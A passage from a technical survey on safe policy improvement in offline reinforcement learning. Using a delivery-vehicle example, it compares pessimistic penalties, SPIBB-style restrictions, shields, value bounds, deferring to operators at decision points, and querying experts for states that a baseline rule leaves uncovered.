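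More recent papers apply the same principle in different ways. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of learned model but also cuts off trajectories at unreliable pairs, and it shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state whose reward is zero. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) studies an update that takes one of two values: the usual estimate minus a penalty, or the reward plus the discounted value of the worst state in the model, as if the action were certain to lead there.

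A value of zero is pessimistic only if no outcome is worse. Liu and colleagues assume that all values lie between zero and a known maximum. In the delivery example, the vehicle gets zero for waiting in $u$ and loses 1,000 by pushing. An engineer who used either method there without first rescaling the rewards would be assuming that the vehicle handles blockages well.

### What the agent does when it gets there

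None of these methods determines how the vehicle should act in $u$. Under R-MIN, waiting and pushing there both have a count of zero and so the same lowest value. The optimizer has to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever action comes first in the list. HALT exists only in the model, so a real vehicle cannot enter it. Scholl and colleagues noticed that DUIPI sometimes chose pairs that never occur in the log. They set the probability of such pairs to zero "if possible", but this is impossible in an unvisited state, where every action is unobserved.

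So a pessimistic value replaces the baseline in the calculation, but the operator still needs a completion for the actual trip. The advantage is that the calculation no longer depends on which completion the operator uses. If −1000 is the lowest possible value at $u$, an estimate that uses it remains a lower bound under every completion.

### An exit that never appears in the log

A low value for $u$ has no effect if the model says the vehicle can't get there. Suppose the log contains ten short trips, all without a blockage, and the count threshold is lower than ten. R-MIN gives $u$ a value of −1000, but the estimated model gives it a probability of zero, so the estimate for "short" is

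$$1 \times 10 + 0 \times (-1000) = 10$$

and the algorithm prefers it to "long", which is worth 8. A reward adjustment with $\kappa = 2$ lowers "short" only to 9.37. MOReL's practical test would probably fail too, because several models trained on the same ten trips have no reason to disagree.

What is missing is pessimism about the chance of an exit. The 95% upper limit from the earlier sections can supply it. After $n$ clean trips (trips without a blockage), its exact value is

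$$q_n = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For ten clean trips the limit is 0.26. The pessimistic value of "short" combines it with the lowest value at $u$:

$$(1-q_n)\times 10 + q_n \times (-1000) = 10 - 1010\,q_n$$

After ten trips this value is about −251, so the algorithm stays on the long route. It accepts "short" once the value exceeds 8, which requires $q_n$ to be below 0.00198. That takes about 1,500 trips without an exit, though the number depends heavily on how bad an exit can be.

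| Lowest possible value at $u$ | Highest acceptable exit chance | Clean short trips needed | Trips under the baseline to collect them | Chance that all are clean if 1% of short trips meet a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14 | 1,400 | 87% |
| −50 | 3.3% | 89 | 8,900 | 41% |
| −190 | 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 5% |
| −1000 | 0.2% | 1,512 | 151,200 | Less than one in a million |

In the last row, the algorithm will almost never accept the short route. This is right if the vehicle pushes at a blockage. If the vehicle always waits, the algorithm forgoes a gain of almost 2 per trip because nobody could rule out something worse. In the first two rows, a log with a few blockages can still justify the short route, but the analyst then needs more trips and the limit for that number of exits.

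This rule is a deduction from elementary statistics, not a published algorithm. It needs no list of possible transitions, because $q_n$ limits the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet been observed. But the calculation treats the value of "long" as certain. If the long route might also have unseen exits, its value needs the same correction. The limit also applies to only one action. For it to hold for 1,000 state-action pairs at once, each pair must satisfy a stricter limit, which raises the number of trips needed from 1,500 to about 5,000.

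Standard error bounds require far more data than the limit above. The bound $e(s,a)$ of Petrik and colleagues allows up to $e/2$ of probability to move to the worst state, and it shrinks only with the square root of the count. In the delivery example, with four states and five actions, "short" would need about 1.1 million trips. The bound is loose because it covers errors in every direction, including those in common outcomes, while the limit above uses the fact that no exits occurred.

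DUIPI errs in the opposite direction. It starts from a Dirichlet prior that treats each possible next state as having already occurred 0.1 times (Scholl, 2021, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*), so it doesn't treat unseen exits as impossible. With two possible outcomes, the estimated chance of a blockage after $n$ clean trips is $0.1/(n+0.2)$. By the published formulas, DUIPI would accept "short" after about 420 clean trips at $\xi = 2.33$, and after about 130 at $\xi = 0.5$. Yet if 0.4% of short trips met a blockage that carried a penalty of 1,000, the short route would be worth only 6, and there would still be a 19% chance of seeing 420 clean trips in a row. The nominal 99% confidence doesn't hold here because the errors are far from normally distributed and the prior favors models with few outcomes.

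### Comparing both policies in the same environment

A test that judges the new policy by its worst case can reject an improvement, because the same unknown fact may also affect the baseline. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which both policies encounter the same uncertain transition. The baseline's return is −10 or 10 depending on that transition, and the new policy's is −9 or 11. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but a cautious test rejects it because its worst return, −9, is lower than the baseline's best, 10.

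They therefore maximize the difference in the worst environment:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi \in \Xi}\;\big(\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big)$$

In this formula, $\xi$ is a possible set of transition probabilities, and $\Xi$ contains all those within the error bounds. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in $\Xi$, that policy is at least as good as the baseline. The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 in one environment and nothing in another, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an average gain of 0.5.

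This approach is hard to compute. In an ordinary worst-case problem, one can find the most harmful transitions state by state. Here the environment has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and in any state that both policies visit, the same transitions have to serve both purposes. Petrik and colleagues show that any Boolean satisfiability problem, a standard hard puzzle about true and false statements, can be rewritten in this form. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard, and so is finding the worst environment for a single given policy.

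The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every environment, so only the new policy's worst case matters. Their approximate algorithm treats these transitions as known by setting the error to zero for the action the baseline takes in each state. They consider this reasonable because the baseline usually generated the data. In tests on a 36-state model of customers using a website, the algorithm was safe and clearly better than the alternatives when samples were few. It also did best in most cases on an energy-trading problem, though that test had only five runs.

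With a partly defined baseline, the algorithm has no baseline action whose error it could set to zero in an uncovered state. The exact objective also has a problem, because $\rho(\pi_b,\xi)$ is undefined in any environment where the baseline reaches uncovered states. $\Xi$ contains such environments even when the baseline is closed, since the error bounds allow any action to lead to any state with some small probability. The analyst can remove these environments by excluding transitions known to be impossible.

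Alternatively, the worst case can range over completions too, with both policies using the same one. This extension isn't in the paper, but the delivery example shows what it would do. If the new policy takes the short route with probability $p$, it gains

$$(p - 0.01)(1.9 + 0.01\,w)$$

over the baseline. For values $w$ at $u$ between −1000 and 0, the second factor lies between −8.1 and 1.9. Any $p$ above 0.01 loses if the vehicle pushes, and any $p$ below 0.01 loses if it waits. The only choice that never loses is the baseline's own 1%. Maximizing the worst-case return instead gives $p = 0$, which is 0.019 worse than the baseline if the vehicle waits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* also has an example in which maximizing the pessimistic return and minimizing regret lead to different choices. For safe policy improvement, the comparison with the baseline is the relevant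 one, and it again requires knowing what the baseline does.

### Penalties and restrictions in experiments

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022), compared the two families on randomly generated environments and on Wet Chicken, the river with the waterfall. The random environments had 50 states and a baseline that performed 90% of the way from random to optimal. In Wet Chicken, the baseline steered toward the middle of the river and acted at random 10% of the time. It scored 29.8, compared with 20.7 for purely random actions and 43.1 for the best policy. They ran each method 10,000 times per setting, with parameters tuned for performance. "Worst 1%" means the average over the worst 1% of runs.

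| Method | Random environments, average | Random environments, worst 1% | Wet Chicken, average | Wet Chicken, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain optimizer | Good | Worst of all | Among the worst | Too low to appear in the plot |
| RaMDP | Top with DUIPI from 20 trajectories | Very poor with small logs | Best | Below the restricting methods |
| DUIPI | Top with RaMDP from 20 trajectories | Very poor below 100 trajectories, best above | Among the worst | Below the restricting methods |
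| R-MIN | Poor with small logs, then catches up | Very poor with small logs | Very poor with small logs, then improves | Below the restricting methods |
| SPIBB | Among the lowest | Good from the start | Very good | Good |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Just behind RaMDP and DUIPI | Best of the SPIBB family | Second to RaMDP | Best |

Penalizing methods thus tend to do better on average and restricting methods better in the worst case, especially with little data. The reason seems to be that, when the log is small, SPIBB and its relatives stay close to a policy known to work, whereas a penalizing method has to choose among poor estimates. The tuned penalties were also mild. DUIPI's best settings, $\xi = 0.1$ and $\xi = 0.5$, correspond to only 54% and 69% confidence.

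In another Wet Chicken test, Scholl and colleagues chose settings that give a meaningful guarantee with 99% confidence. The baseline acted at random 20% of the time and scored 29.5. They excluded SPIBB because they calculated that it would need a threshold of about 1.8 million. With up to 50,000 logged steps, DUIPI only reproduced the baseline without its random moves. With 500,000 steps, its worst 1% averaged 37.7 and its guaranteed level was 37.2. Adv-Soft-SPIBB, the repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, reached 31.4 with a guaranteed 21.5, or 33.7 with a tighter error estimate. DUIPI, the penalizing method, was clearly better with that much data, although its guarantee relies on approximations that nobody has proved accurate.

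These results show how much the fallback helps, but they don't test what happens where a partly defined baseline provides none, because both baselines covered every state. The random moves in Wet Chicken also gave every action a chance to appear in the log, and the river has 25 positions, so bad outcomes rarely went unrecorded for long.

### Does pessimism penalize the wrong actions?

A pessimistic method can reject an action that the log documents very well, simply because the states it leads to are individually rare. Suppose an action occurs 1,000 times, leads to 200 different states five times each, and earns about 10 on average. With a threshold of 10, R-MIN gives every pair in those 200 states the lowest value, say −20. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the action's own estimate falls to about −19 plus its immediate reward. Yet the log contains 1,000 examples of what happened next under the baseline,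 and on average it went well. SPIBB's proof uses exactly such continuations. (Actions that fan out like this also broke the original proof for Soft-SPIBB.)

Scholl defends the spreading of the penalty. He writes that the low value has to enter every round of evaluation because uncertainty about a state-action pair should also affect the pairs likely to lead to it. A high count shows where an action leads, but not whether the agent will have enough data to choose well there. Liu and colleagues observed SPIBB failing with an estimated baseline, which is another reason for caution in rare states.

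The penalty is also modest unless rare states together make up a large share of an action's outcomes. If an action with 1,000 observations leads to a single poorly known state ten times, R-MIN lowers the action's estimate by about $0.01 \times 0.95 \times 30 = 0.29$.

Which side is right depends on whether the baseline covers the rare states. Where it does, the new policy can do what the baseline did, so the logged continuations are valid evidence, which the penalty discards. In an uncovered state, the continuations show how the old system responded, but the new system may respond differently. This suggests combining the two approaches by copying the baseline on bootstrapped pairs in covered states and assigning the lowest possible value to uncovered states. If 10 of the 200 states were uncovered, the action's estimate would fall from 10 to about 8.5 instead of to −19. The combination would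 still need the confidence limit for exits that haven't occurred yet, and it doesn't seem to have been tested in any published work.

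## Can outside knowledge or a human operator supply what is missing?

Pessimistic estimates can steer the agent away from uncovered states, but they don't determine what it should do if it reaches one. People who know the system may be able to help, because they may know which outcomes would be disasters, which transitions are possible, or which action to take. Disasters are often the easiest of these to write down, because the list can be short even when there are too many states to list. In a maze game, for example, the rule "don't get eaten" applies to every position on the board.

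### Shielded SPIBB

Galesloot and colleagues use such a list to add a shield to SPIBB. The user specifies the unsafe states, some target states, and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is. The algorithm then takes five steps.

1. For every possible transition, it computes an interval that probably contains the true probability. The interval extends on each side of a smoothed estimate by the margin

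$$\eta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the acceptable failure probability for the whole model divided by the number of possible transitions.

2. For every state and action, it computes the worst-case probability $P$ of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state:

$$P(s,a) = \min_{T}\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,P(s'), \qquad P(s) = \max_a P(s,a)$$

The minimum is over all probability distributions within the intervals. $P$ is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones.

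3. It removes every action for which $P(s,a)$ is not above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a risk threshold set by the user.
4. It divides the baseline's probability for the removed actions equally among the remaining actions in the same state.
5. It runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline and treats all removed actions as bootstrapped, whatever their counts, so that their probability stays at zero.

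Suppose an action was tried 100 times, and five of those tries ended in an unsafe state while the rest reached a target. With ten possible transitions in the model and an overall failure probability of 0.1, the margin is 0.16. The worst-case risk is then about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.2 removes the action.

With high probability, every remaining action lets the agent reach a target safely with a probability of at least $1-\theta$, provided that the agent always chooses the safest actions afterwards. But the new policy may not do so. If it takes an action with a 10% risk ten times in a row, it ends in an unsafe state 65% of the time, although each action passes a threshold of 0.2. Galesloot and colleagues ignore risks already taken because this keeps the computation tractable.

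The guarantee of improvement also changes, since SPIBB now improves on the shielded baseline, which can be worse than the original. In the delivery example, a shield that removes the short route lowers the baseline's value from 8.019 to 8.

Redistributing the probability equally can also make a closed baseline reach uncovered states. Suppose the delivery baseline has a rule for the blocked position $u$, but the user marks $u$ as unsafe and the log contains few short trips. The shield removes "short" and divides its probability of 0.01 equally between "long" and "untried", if the untried road looks safe. The vehicle now reaches the uncovered state $v$ once in 200 trips, although the original baseline never went there. Dividing the 0.01 in proportion to the baseline's own probabilities would avoid this, because "untried" would stay at zero. This problem is a deduction from the published formula.

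Alternatively, the user can list all uncovered states as unsafe. The shield then limits exits and, unlike the deletion procedure, can keep an action with a small but nonzero risk of an exit. But its intervals require a lot of data. With ten possible transitions, the short route would need about 27,000 trips without a blockage to pass a threshold of 0.01. With the exact limit for trips without a blockage, it would need about 460 at the same confidence level.

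### What a shield can determine in an unvisited state

If an action has no observations, the margin is infinite, and each possible outcome could have almost any probability. In the worst case, the action then leads to its worst possible next state. In unvisited states, the shield therefore relies only on the list of possible transitions and its calculations for the states they lead to.

Knowledge of the possible outcomes can alone be enough for the shield to turn a harmful default into the right one. Suppose that pushing in $u$ always damages the vehicle and waiting always ends the trip safely. If the user marks "damaged" as unsafe and "trip ended safely" as a target, the shield removes "push", even though the log contains no blockage. The uniform default gave each action a probability of 0.5, and step 4 moves the 0.5 for "push" to "wait". The value at $u$ rises from −500 to 0, so always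 taking the short route is worth 9.9 instead of 4.9.

It can't do this if both actions might end badly. Suppose another vehicle could hit the waiting one, perhaps once in a million blockages. Without data, the worst-case probability of success is practically zero for both actions. This violates the method's assumption that every state has at least one action passing the threshold. In practice, the algorithm then keeps the action closest to the threshold and any others within a small distance of it. Here it would keep both, and the vehicle would again push half the time.

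### Results on four test problems

Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded SPIBB on four problems and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They also shielded DUIPI, which penalizes uncertain values, by giving every removed action a value of minus infinity. "Worst 1%" means the average of the ten worst runs.

| Problem | States | Unsafe outcome | Risk threshold | Findings for the shielded methods |
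|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 50 | Falling into one of five traps | 0.2 | Better with small logs, though average performance starts slightly below zero |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Going over the waterfall | 0.2 | Better with small logs, and generally better in the worst 1% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Falling into a hole | 0.2 | Almost never a negative return |
| Pacman | About 118,000 | Being caught by a ghost | 0.01 | Worst 1% better than the unshielded average at every log size |

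With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods converged to similar performance. On Frozen Lake, small logs produced cautious policies that avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

The Pacman result is the most relevant to baselines with gaps. When the log is small, the estimated baseline is mostly the uniform default, and the shield corrects it by removing actions. At first, the data contribute little to those removals. If each ghost can make four moves, an action has up to 16 outcomes, and the model has about 7.5 million possible transitions. The published formula then gives a margin above 1 for any action with fewer than ten observations, so the interval excludes no values.

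The comparison favors the shielded methods because they use information about the possible transitions and unsafe states, and the unshielded methods don't. The baselines also acted at random at least half the time, so removing dangerous actions was an easy way to improve them. A hand-written rule probably takes fewer dangerous actions in the states it covers, so a shield would probably help less there. In uncovered states where the default is random, a shield could help just as much.

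In some of the problems, the shielded baseline became worse as the log grew. With little data the intervals are wide, so the shield removes many actions. With more data the intervals narrow, so more of the baseline's random actions pass the same threshold. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that work well for small logs and used them for all log sizes. A user who collects more data would have to lower the threshold to keep the shield equally strict.

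### Value bounds that need no transition data

A shield divides outcomes into safe and unsafe ones, but some exits are merely expensive. Engelen and colleagues calculate how good or bad the future can be from the rewards and the list of possible transitions alone. They imagine that an opponent picks the next state after every action, and compare this with the case where a helper picks it:

$$V_{\text{worst}}(s) = \max_a \min_{s'}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma V_{\text{worst}}(s')\big]$$

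$$V_{\text{best}}(s) = \max_a \max_{s'}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma V_{\text{best}}(s')\big]$$

In both formulas, $s'$ ranges over the states that the action can lead to. The optimal policy's value lies between these two bounds whatever the true transition probabilities are.

Engelen and colleagues use the bounds to delete actions before SPIBB runs. If an action's best-case value is lower than the worst-case value of the state, no optimal policy takes it. Suppose the untried road leads to a river at $v$, where a successful crossing brings a reward of 5 and a failed one brings −1,000. The best case for "untried" is 5 and the long route guarantees 8, so the algorithm can delete "untried" without any trips on that road.

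In experiments by Engelen and colleagues, these deletions reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in the taxi and Pac-Man environments but had no effect in the other three. They also tried to use the exact formulas for the transition probabilities, which can give sharper bounds. One solver took six hours to establish that it could not delete a single state-action pair in the 25-cell gridworld, and another gave no answer within 12 hours.

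The bounds could also help decide whether an exit is tolerable, though this is only a suggestion and doesn't appear in their paper. At the blocked position, waiting gives 0 for certain and pushing gives −1000, so both bounds are 0. The calculation also shows that waiting achieves the lower bound, so waiting can serve as the completion. The analyst then no longer has to allow for a loss of 1,000 at every blockage. With the confidence limit from the previous section, 14 short trips without a blockage are enough to prefer the short route, instead of 1,512.

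More generally, let $G'$ and $G_b$ be the expected discounted rewards of the new policy and the baseline before any exit, and let $d'(u)$ and $d_b(u)$ be their discounted exit probabilities at $u$. The new policy's exits are tolerable, however the baseline's own gaps are filled, if

$$G' + \sum_{u} d'(u)\,V_{\text{worst}}(u) \;\ge\; G_b + \sum_{u} d_b(u)\,V_{\text{best}}(u) - \zeta$$

In the delivery example, the left side is 9.9 for a policy that always takes the short route, and the right side is $8.019-\zeta$. The value bounds need no transition data, but the exit probabilities do.

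The lower bound holds only if the agent follows the worst-case plan after an exit. If the default is random, the analyst has to take the minimum over actions instead of the maximum, which gives −1000 at $u$.

The test is often inconclusive in random environments because it gives an unlikely outcome as much weight as a certain one. Suppose an agent can leave an uncovered state by a move that succeeds 90% of the time, and each attempt gives a reward of −1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the expected discounted return is about −1.1, but the lower bound is −20 because the opponent makes every attempt fail. The bounds are most useful where at least one action has a limited set of possible outcomes, all of them acceptable, such as a reliable emergency stop.

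### Changing the policy only at decision points

Sharma and colleagues leave the difficult states to whoever is already in charge. Their method, Decision Points RL, permits an action in a state only if

$$N(s,a) \ge N_{\wedge} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) \ge \hat V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

where the estimates are the average logged returns after taking $a$ in $s$ and after visiting $s$. A state with such an action is a decision point. Everywhere else, the output is the instruction "DEFER". The algorithm then plans over the decision points alone and treats the logged steps between two of them as one long transition.

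With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy satisfies

$$\rho(\pi') - \rho(\pi_b) \;\ge\; -\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{\wedge}}\log\frac{C(N_{\wedge})}{\delta}}$$

where $C(N_{\wedge})$ is the number of state-action pairs that reach the threshold. The proof writes the difference in performance as an average of advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the baseline's usual choice. Deferring has an advantage of exactly zero, because the baseline then acts as it always did. Only the frequently observed pairs can contribute an error, so rarely visited states do not weaken the bound. The proof averages one return per trajectory, so the threshold should count trajectories that contain the pair rather than all its occurrences.

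For the 25-state grid with four actions, $C$ is at most 100. With values between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\zeta = \delta = 0.1$, this bound requires about 276,000 observations per pair, compared with 17 million for the two-successor formula. At a practical threshold of 20 observations, the bound still allows a loss of almost 12, so it gives no useful guarantee.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a small problem in which a good action leads to many rarely visited states. A pessimistic method did poorly there, even with fairly large logs, while Decision Points RL used the logged returns. They also tested a 10-by-10 grid with a "careless" expert, who acts optimally except in a few states, where they take the worst action 90% of the time. Over 500 logs, Decision Points RL matched the other methods on average and did better in the worst runs. SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate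 the baseline.

It also performed well on five Atari games with 100,000 logged steps each, although the paper describes these logs inconsistently. They come from an expert that takes the worst action half the time according to the main text, but from a mix of a fully trained network and a partly trained one according to the appendix.

The medical experiment used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The 16 possible actions combined four levels of intravenous fluid with four levels of blood-pressure medication. Sharma and colleagues trained on 500 patient trajectories and evaluated the policies on 1,000 others. Their method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, and it was the only one with a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. That estimate relies on old records and an estimated model of the doctors' behavior, which Sharma and colleagues expect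 to be imperfect in places. Because the policy makes few changes, a doctor can review them individually.

### Deferring when there is no rule

In the hospital, "DEFER" means a doctor decides. If the baseline is a written rule, "DEFER" has no effect in a state the rule does not cover.

As with SPIBB, a closed baseline avoids this problem in the version for finite state sets because the new policy takes only actions that the baseline also takes. The version for continuous states counts actions in nearby states, so it has the same weakness as SPIBB with pseudo-counts.

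Like SPIBB's bound, the bound for an open baseline holds only if the operator keeps handling exits as before, which may be hard to ensure when exits become more frequent. If the delivery vehicle makes 50 trips a day, the baseline causes a blockage about every 200 days, while a policy that always takes the short route causes one every two days. A person who could once drive out to inspect each blockage may now have to decide by telephone, or may stop answering promptly, and the bound would then no longer apply.

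### Asking the designer or an expert

Someone may already know the missing rule, or an expert may be able to write one. The standard method for getting such answers is DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues in which an expert gives the correct action for the states the learner visits. The expert usually controls the first round. In later rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions while the learner collects new states, which keeps early mistakes from leading the learner too far off course. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$, where $T$ is the length of the task and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over.

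DAgger was tested on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. In a real plant, an unfinished policy would have to enter states the baseline does not cover before anyone could label them with the right actions, and safe policy improvement rules out such trial runs. A simulator like the one for the steel plant would remove the danger if it is accurate in those states.

The analyst can also ask all the questions before deployment. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends asking the expert once about a batch of states when answers are expensive or slow. To choose the batch, the analyst can use the list of possible transitions to trace which uncovered states the new policy could reach, then ask for a rule in each. The answers may lead to further uncovered states, so the analyst repeats the search until it finds no more,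 at which point the policy is closed. For the policy that always takes the short route, the analyst only needs to ask what the vehicle should do at a blockage. This procedure follows from the definition of a closed policy, and it is only as reliable as the list of transitions.

If nobody can list the transitions, the system has to request help when an exit happens. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help in states that are novel or risky. It treats a state as novel when several trained copies of the policy disagree about the action, and as risky when the estimated probability of completing the task is low. The user sets thresholds on these two estimates to control how often it requests help, so the method works only as well as the estimates do. Novelty is easier to detect for a written rule, because the software can check whether the rule has an entry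 for the state.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough that the learner could learn it if mistakes were harmless. If the number of states is finite and the right action in each state doesn't change, the learner can store each answer and never ask about the same state twice. But it may still have to ask about every state it meets that the baseline policy doesn't cover.

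In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) allow infinitely many states and assume that knowledge transfers between similar states, less reliably as the distance between them grows. Their learner asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. They prove that, under standard learning assumptions, both its average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of questions approach zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible. Convergence can be extremely slow. In a state space with $n$ dimensions, their bound on the total loss over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With five dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss takes about 4,000 times as many steps.

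Their learner starts without any data, and they leave the use of an existing log to future work. The assumption about similar states could also fail when a baseline has gaps. A blockage may look much like the open road to the vehicle's sensors, and then the learner would not ask for help.

### When is asking cheaper than collecting more data?

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, compare the two costs directly. Let one answer from an expert cost $C$ times as much as one logged step of the expert's own behavior. For the same budget, their bounds on the loss of the learned policy are roughly

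$$\frac{\mu H \log B}{n} \;\text{ with } n \text{ answers}, \qquad \frac{R H \log B}{C\,n} \;\text{ with } Cn \text{ logged steps}$$

Here $H$ is the length of a run, $R$ is the highest possible total reward, $B$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\mu$ is an upper bound on the reward lost through one wrong action, as $u$ was for DAgger. Asking has the better bound when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. If the total reward is at most 100 and a wrong action loses at most 2, asking keeps its advantage until an answer costs about 50 times as much as a logged step. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ is close to $R$, and asking has no advantage by this measure.

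Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps. When an answer and a logged step counted as equal effort, their interactive method, Stagger, was better and more stable than plain imitation of the recordings. On several of the robots, it matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labeled states. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

They also study a learner that starts from recordings and then asks questions, as an analyst with a log and access to the designer would usually do. They prove that the combined method is not much worse than using either source alone, and construct a problem in which it needs far less labeled data than either. All these results assume that the expert always chooses the same action in a given state and has an answer for every state.

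Learning from an expert's answers also requires trial runs, which are usually a greater obstacle to safe policy improvement than the number of questions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) presents an algorithm that reuses the expert's answers. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the bound on the number of questions then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^4$, but the bound on the number of trial runs still grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Under these bounds, halving the error takes 4 times as many questions and 16 times as many runs. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets separate limits on questions and on steps in the environment, and stops training when either is reached.

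General bounds probably understate the value of asking a person about a rare state. At 50 trips a day, the delivery vehicle's log records the old system's response to a blockage about once every 200 days, whereas the designer can describe that response in a minute.

An answer such as "wait" provides a rule, but the analyst still needs data on how often blockages occur and some justification for any claim about how well waiting works. If the designer can also guarantee that waiting causes no loss beyond the trip itself, collecting the 14 clean short trips takes about 1,400 trips under the baseline, or four weeks. Without that guarantee, collecting the 1,512 clean short trips would take more than eight years, and the vehicle would almost certainly meet a blockage first.

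The designer's guarantee has to be correct, but nobody has tested it in operation. *Physical AI* notes that collecting corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. Unlike the rules for covered states, a rule the designer writes today for a state the system has never entered has no record of use. A simulator or a staged blockage could provide some evidence before the new policy makes the state common.
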